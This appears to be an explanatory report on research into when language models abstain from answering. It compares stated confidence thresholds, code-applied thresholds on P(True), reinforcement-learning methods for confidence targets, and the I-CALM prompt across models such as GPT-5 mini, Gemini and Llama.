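A model that ignores the threshold may lack a usable estimate to compare with it. Moon supplied the estimate, so the model only had to compare two percentages. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct (from 20% to 95%), gave the threshold rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

Moon scored each model by how much more likely it was to give the answer at a 50% threshold than at a 90% one. The right decision changes between those thresholds when the supplied probability is between 60% and 85%. It stays the same at 20%, 40% and 95%, so Moon subtracted any difference that appeared there. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

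The finished OLMo 3 became more cautious when the threshold rose, though not by enough. With a threshold of 50%, it was equally likely to give or withhold its answer when the supplied probability was 55%. With a threshold of 90%, that point rose only to 68%. For Tulu 3, the point fell from 11% to 5%, so the stricter threshold made it slightly more willing to answer.

Some of the models could compare the percentages when they were given nothing else. When Moon removed the question and the answer, the average rose to 0.18, and two stages of Tulu 3 reached about 0.5. Seeing their own answer seems to have interfered with the comparison. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so for them the test didn't fully replace the self-assessment.

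Larger models scored higher on this test but did no better at deciding when to withhold their own answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.31, each on only 20 questions. With the naming line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

### How confidence can matter when the number doesn't

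These flat responses are compatible with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in which steering a model's confidence changed how often it refused. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 40%, and this cutoff depends on its training and the wording of the prompt but not on any number stated there. Lowering the model's confidence by steering would make it decline more often, but raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% would change nothing.

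Some models do decline more often as the stated threshold rises. The four leading models in the *Nature* case study by Kalai and colleagues did, and so did GPT-4o, although GPT-4o did not decline at the confidence the prompt called for. Moon tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the detailed tests used models with at most 8 billion. Wang and colleagues included commercial models, but neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

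Moon did put four of the small models through 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, for comparison with the case study. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the four leading models had lost between 0.05 and 0.31 points per question. Three of the small ones lost between 1.95 and 2.47. The finished OLMo 3 lost only 0.36, which looks comparable, but it got there by declining 88% of the questions. All 24 answers it gave were wrong. (The question samples and graders differed, so only the large gaps mean much.)

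### Applying the threshold in code

If a model won't apply a threshold, a program can do it. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence. Moon used P(True), the self-check score from Phalod's tests, which is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer:

1. The model answers the question under an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, the program shows the model that answer and reads off P(True). Moon asked twice, with "True" and "False" in both orders, and averaged the results.
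3. The raw probability is usually too high, so the developer recalibrates it on questions with known answers. If answers with a raw score of 95% turn out to be right 60% of the time, the program treats 95% as 60%.
4. The program gives the answer only if the recalibrated figure is above the threshold.

With this method, a stricter threshold can never produce more answers. That guarantees consistency but not a good score.

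The next table compares this external threshold with the prompt that named "I abstain". A right answer earns 1 point, and declining earns the threshold (0.75 points at 75%, for example). Scores are points per 100 questions above what a model would get by declining everything. The last column shows the score if the program gave every right answer and declined the rest.

| Threshold | Prompt: answered | Prompt: right | External: answered | External: right | Prompt: score | External: score | Perfect choice |
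|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The external threshold clearly helped at 50%, where the prompt had made the models far too cautious. At 75% the difference could be chance, and at 90% both methods scored about the same as declining everything. The gain at 50% seems to come from answering more questions rather than choosing better ones. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those with the highest P(True) were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than those the models had chosen to give, a difference that could also be chance. So the models' own decisions contained about as much information as P(True), but the models used the wrong cutoff for answering.

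Recalibration was essential. With raw P(True) and a 75% threshold, the program scored 10 fewer points per 100 questions than it would have by declining every question. In a later experiment with the finished OLMo 3 and the same threshold, the method still lost points after recalibration on 100 labelled questions, but gained points when 200 were used.

The labelled questions must also resemble the ones the system will face. Moon's table used the test questions' labels, leaving out each question's own label when scoring it. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored 6.6 points per 100 below declining everything. The naming line alone would have scored slightly above zero. The same P(True) evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA, so the cutoff was too lenient. Calibrating on PopQA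 and applying the result to TriviaQA made the program too cautious but did no harm, and the program beat the naming line by about 10 points per 100 at the 50% threshold.

Terven and colleagues had the same trouble with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and set a 65% threshold, which allows at most 35% of the answers to be wrong. The error rate was 23% on new TriviaQA questions but 63% on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Strict grading inflates the second figure somewhat. When they reviewed a sample of 150 replies, 40 of the 62 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right, though the sample wasn't representative enough to correct the totals.

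### A demand for 95% confidence in code

An external threshold can't help much if a model's confidence has little to do with whether it is correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found this weak link between confidence and correctness in four open models that write code, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They checked whether each program was correct by running it against a set of tests.

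Rathnasuriya and Yang tried a prompt that told models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The prompt stated a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining. On a task to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, the model OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for the sum of two squares instead. Rathnasuriya and Yang report the same tendency to write code in all four models. Because they give only this example and no abstention rates, their report shows that the prompt can fail but not how often.

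On one set of beginners' programming problems, the average probability that OpenCoder gave to each piece of its code was 92.4% for programs that passed the tests and 92.2% for programs that failed. This probability measures the model's certainty about the next word or symbol, not its chance of having solved the task. The researchers tried 23 measures of uncertainty on four models and two sets of problems, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

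On a harder set of problems, selecting programs by confidence could do worse than selecting them at random. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the problems and Qwen2.5-Coder 8.2%, but every program in each model's most confident tenth failed.

Recalibration brought the confidence figures much closer to actual success rates but did not make them useful. For CodeLlama on the beginners' problems, it nearly halved the error in the predicted chance of success, but the predictions were still hardly better than using the model's average success rate for every program.

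### Training a model to follow the number

Moon also tried to teach the finished OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold, using 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model was trained to answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and to reply "I don't know" otherwise.

The model did not learn a general rule for applying thresholds. It answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. At the 75% threshold it answered 1%. It may have had too little to generalise from, because its training included only two thresholds, and at one of them, 90%, the right reply was nearly always "I don't know".

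A second version, trained on four thresholds, behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at a 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It almost never reversed itself. But at 75% it still did no better than declining every question, and Moon trained this version only once.

In both versions, the model's learned behavior depended on the exact prompt. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, with the threshold at 75%, the share of questions the two versions answered jumped to about 93%. A developer could easily add such a line for reasons unrelated to abstention.

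Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its results instead of showing it the right reply. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a step in the arithmetic.

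The usual training method, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, also divides each attempt's distance from that average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose that six of eight attempts give a wrong answer and two decline:

- At a 50% threshold, a wrong answer scores −1 and the average is −0.75. Each refusal is 0.75 above the average, and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.43.
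- At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer scores −9 and the average is −6.75. Each refusal is 6.75 above the average, and the spread is 3.9.

Dividing by the spread gives 1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns. The same happens in any group with only two different scores. The penalty can affect learning only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

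He and colleagues removed the division. A few strict prompts could then dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. They therefore shrank all the rewards for strict thresholds, gradually increasing the shrinkage during training. At a 90% threshold, the rewards moved from +1 and −9 towards +0.1 and −0.9. The ratio between the rewards stays the same, so the best decision does too.

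Terven and colleagues had also trained a model on stated thresholds without dividing by the spread, and saw no reliable benefit. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a control whose rewards ignored the threshold. They used fully shrunken rewards from the start. With those rewards, when the model answers on every attempt in a group, changing the threshold shifts all the scores equally, and subtracting the average cancels the shift. The method of He and colleagues failed in the same way when they used fully shrunken rewards throughout. The cancellation probably explains part of Terven and colleagues' result, though they also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues.

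Training with the gradual schedule worked. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight sets of questions, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, He and colleagues varied the target one percentage point at a time. Abstention rose steadily with the target, accuracy generally met it, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

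Building the threshold into the model had no large advantage over applying it in code. He and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a model to state its confidence and then applies the threshold in code. Applying the threshold in code earned a higher overall score with the 4-billion-parameter model, while training it in earned a higher score with a 30-billion-parameter model.

An average accuracy of 81% still misses a 90% target, and the largest misses were on obscure facts. On the revised SimpleQA questions, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. Those shortfalls are about what we would see if only 8% or 9% of the models' answers were right at every target. When the models had to answer every question, they got 5% and 8% right, so declining more questions barely improved the accuracy of the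 answers they still gave.

He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often reflect missing facts, which limits how much confidence estimates can help. But a model that recognised how few of the facts it knew could have met a 90% target by declining to answer almost every question. These models had learned to respond to the stated target but still badly misjudged what they knew.

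## A prompt that combines confidence, payoffs and principles

Models often ignore a threshold in the prompt, but a refusal instruction can contain more than a number. Results from the 2025 Abstain-QA benchmark suggested that strict wording and step-by-step reasoning can help models abstain, and Kirichenko and colleagues got more abstention from a system prompt that describes when to decline. I-CALM, a prompt from 2026, provides stronger evidence for instructions because its designers measured both the errors it prevented and the right answers it lost.

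### Three parts and a best guess

I-CALM combines:

- a request for the model's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1
- payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"
- five short principles, which tell the model to be truthful, humble and responsible, to honour reason and clarity, and to make no assumptions without evidence

The payoffs imply a threshold of 70%. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which reaches 0.4 when p is 70%. The prompt doesn't give this threshold, so the model has to work it out.

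After replying "I don't know", the model must add its best guess in the same reply. A deployed system could hide the guess from the user, but it lets researchers judge the refusal. If the guess is wrong, the refusal prevented an error. If it is right, the refusal cost a right answer. The designers count these guesses together with the answers the model gave:

errors caught = wrong guesses after refusals / all wrong answers and guesses

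right answers kept = right answers given / all right answers and guesses

targeting score = errors caught + right answers kept − 1.

A model that declines 40% of questions at random withholds about 40% of its wrong answers and keeps about 60% of its right ones, so it scores 0. A model that declines every question it would get wrong and no others scores 1. The invented model that withheld 180 of its 300 wrong answers and kept 600 of its 700 right ones would score 0.46.

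### GPT-5 mini on obscure and well-known facts

The designers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about subjects that range from well-known to obscure. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini simply answered the questions, 52.3% of its answers were wrong.

The researchers compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly doesn't know. They also compared it with a threshold applied outside the model. For this, a separate prompt asked for an answer and a confidence figure, without payoffs or principles, and a program kept the most confident answers, as many as I-CALM gave.

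The table shows results per 1,000 questions. The counts and points are approximations calculated from the rates. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to every method, although the other prompts didn't include them.

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Errors caught | Right answers kept | Targeting score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 227 | 63 | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 | 448 |
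| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 | 338 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 | 374 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 400 |

The plain instruction cut coverage to 29%. It prevented most of the errors but lost more than half of the right answers. I-CALM raised coverage to 56.4%, and its refusals were better targeted, though not quite as well as with the outside threshold.

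The targeting score isn't enough to decide which prompt a developer should use, because it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer does. I-CALM gave roughly 140 more right answers than the plain instruction and 140 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. Under I-CALM's own payoffs, the plain instruction scored much better than I-CALM, and I-CALM scored worse than declining every question. Only 64.5% of I-CALM's answers were right, and it needed 70% to match declining.

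### Gemini and Llama

The plain instruction affected the other two models very differently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70.4% of the questions, while Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, or about 30 of 14,267. *Dr. No* describes abstention prompting as a "coarse global control", which fits Llama well.

I-CALM helped Llama most. With it, Llama answered 44.7% of the questions and had a targeting score of 0.490, compared with 0.275 for a threshold on its stated confidence at the same coverage. Its decisions under I-CALM therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it stated under the simpler prompt, but 51.5% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

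Gemini's improvement is mostly an effect of the measurement. Its targeting score rose from 0.306 with the plain instruction to 0.380 with I-CALM, but the answers it gave were almost equally good:

| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, per 1,000 questions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right guesses after refusals | Wrong guesses after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 475 | 229 | 93 | 203 |
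| I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 66 | 228 |

I-CALM's refusals look better justified because the guesses that followed them were worse. A user who never saw those guesses would notice little difference between the prompts.

The principles may discourage good guesses. When the designers gave GPT-5 mini only the principle about evidence, 61.4% of its answers and guesses together were wrong, compared with 55.5% when it had no principles. With the full set of principles, 55.0% were wrong, so this objection applies less to GPT-5 mini's targeting score than to Gemini's.

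### What each part contributes

The designers removed one part of I-CALM at a time and tested GPT-5 mini again.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

The payoffs did most to make GPT-5 mini abstain, since removing them raised coverage by 20 percentage points. Asking for confidence prevented blanket refusal. Without that request, coverage fell to 25%, below the plain instruction's 29%.

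It isn't clear how the request does this. The prompt's format puts the confidence after the answer, so the model can't use the figure when deciding whether to answer. The model might be more likely to give a doubtful answer because it can attach a low figure to it.

The balance between payoffs and principles varied by model. The next table starts with a prompt that includes a request for confidence and the points for right and wrong answers, then adds the remaining parts of the prompt in two steps.

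| Prompt | GPT-5 mini: coverage | Score | Gemini: coverage | Score | Llama: coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, +1 and −1 | 85% | 0.21 | 85% | 0.22 | 93% | 0.08 |
| Plus 0.4 points for abstaining | 69% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.22 | 78% | 0.24 |
| Plus the principles (I-CALM) | 56% | 0.44 | 71% | 0.38 | 45% | 0.49 |

The reward for abstaining had a large effect on GPT-5 mini but almost none on Gemini, which became more cautious only when the designers added the principles.

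With all five principles, 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% with none. No single principle accounts for the whole reduction. Leaving out any one of them raised the share of wrong answers to between 35.9% and 38.1%. Using only the principle about evidence gave 36.5%, which is most of the reduction.

### The size of the payoffs

Offering GPT-5 mini a reward for abstaining affected its behavior much more than changing the size of the reward did. The experiment varied this reward, g, from 0.2 to 0.8 points and kept the rest of the I-CALM prompt the same. The confidence threshold for answering is (1 + g)/2.

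| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

At the 90% threshold, no more than 10% of the answers should have been wrong, but 37.9% were, slightly more than at the 60% threshold. OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini was equally unresponsive to the threshold, with coverage between 53% and 55% at all four thresholds.

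The pattern also held with extreme payoffs. In a version of the prompt that seems to have left out the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 barely changed the share of errors caught, which went from 48.1% to 47.4%. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about penalties. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points, far more than a right answer earned, did make the model more cautious. But it still kept 67.7% of its right answers, even though declining every question would have earned the most points.

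GPT-5 mini ran with its reasoning set to minimal, so it had little opportunity to calculate a threshold. Instead, the payoffs seem to have worked as a general hint that abstaining is acceptable, and the exact numbers made little difference. A model that reasons at length might do better.

### Easier and harder questions

The designers also tested the prompt on TriviaQA, where models make fewer mistakes, and SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of 1,000 difficult questions. In 14 of the 15 pairings of five models with three question sets, adding the reward raised the targeting score, and adding the principles raised it further. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where the principles helped the model catch more errors but also made it withhold too many right answers, and its score fell from 0.181 to 0.120.

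A higher targeting score often made little difference to the answers that users would see. On TriviaQA, the error rate among GPT-5 mini's answers was 14.5% when it simply answered and 13.6% with I-CALM. Gemini's went from 7.8% to 8.0%. Llama's fell from 43.4% to 28.0%, but it was already 28.7% with the basic prompt that included confidence and points. Llama was still answering 99.5% of the questions with that prompt, so nearly all of the reduction must have come from better answers or a format that was easier to grade.

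On SimpleQA Verified, I-CALM barely helped GPT-5 mini. The model answered 73.6% of the questions and got 87.1% of those answers wrong, compared with 87.3% when it simply answered. It had declined a much larger share of the PopQA questions, even though it knew many more of the answers. A threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better, with 84.6% of answers wrong when the same share of questions was answered. For Gemini, the plain instruction had a higher targeting score than I-CALM, 0.177 against 0.092.

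The subject's popularity also mattered within PopQA. On the third of questions whose subjects had the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's error rate from 65% under the basic prompt to 53%. The reduction was slightly larger than for popular subjects, but wrong answers still outnumbered right ones.

### Comparing methods at the same coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the same coverage because declining more questions can by itself lower the error rate.

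By this standard, the wordings for GPT-5 mini differ less than their targeting scores suggest. I-CALM reports that all its payoff and principle settings fall close to a single curve, on which more abstention goes with fewer errors. The plain instruction also seems close to that curve. It led the model to answer 29% of the questions, with about 22% of those answers wrong. A program that applied a threshold to the model's stated confidence, under the version without principles, answered 27%, with 18% of those answers wrong. Changing the wording mostly traded coverage against errors and did little to reduce errors at a given level of coverage.

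Zhang and colleagues found something similar for training. They studied TruthRL, a method that rewards a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. For each question a trained model declined, they checked whether the original model had answered it wrongly. They then applied outside thresholds to the original model, set to decline equally often:

| Method | Declined questions that the original model got wrong |
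|---|---|
| Threshold on the answer's probability | 59.5% |
| Threshold on how much the meaning varies over repeated answers | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

These figures are averages over nine combinations of model and question set. With a good enough measure of confidence, the outside threshold worked as well as the trained model for deciding which questions to decline. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly.

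Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer accurately and used a separate threshold to decide when to abstain. The threshold relied on a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity which answers were right. On average, this combination had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and a developer could still change the threshold afterwards. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of a commercial model usually don't have, whereas I-CALM needs only a prompt.

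### Which errors remain

I-CALM also combines its prompt with a confidence cutoff in code. It uses a fifth of the PopQA questions to find the lowest cutoff that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among answers below a chosen target. The cutoff applies to every answer the model produces, including its guesses after a refusal.

For a target of 30%, which matches the threshold in I-CALM's payoffs, the cutoff was a stated confidence of 74%. On the remaining questions, the program gave an answer 43% of the time, and 24% of those answers were wrong. By I-CALM's payoffs, that earns about 450 points per 1,000 questions, compared with 338 when the model made its own decisions. The plain instruction earns about as much but gives roughly 100 fewer right answers. Prompts without the principles, or without the reward for abstaining, gave nearly the same result once the program applied a cutoff,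 so neither part had made the stated confidence much more informative at that level.

These figures help explain why 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong under I-CALM, about 200 per 1,000 questions. Roughly half of these wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 74%, above the 70% at which the payoffs favored answering. Most of the others had a stated confidence below 70%, so the model answered even though the payoffs favored declining at that confidence.

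A program can withhold low-confidence errors, but raising the cutoff removes high-confidence errors only slowly. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 94%, 14% were wrong, whereas a calibrated model would have got at most 6% wrong. For a target error rate of 10%, the designers found no cutoff that qualified under any version of the prompt, so the program declined every question.
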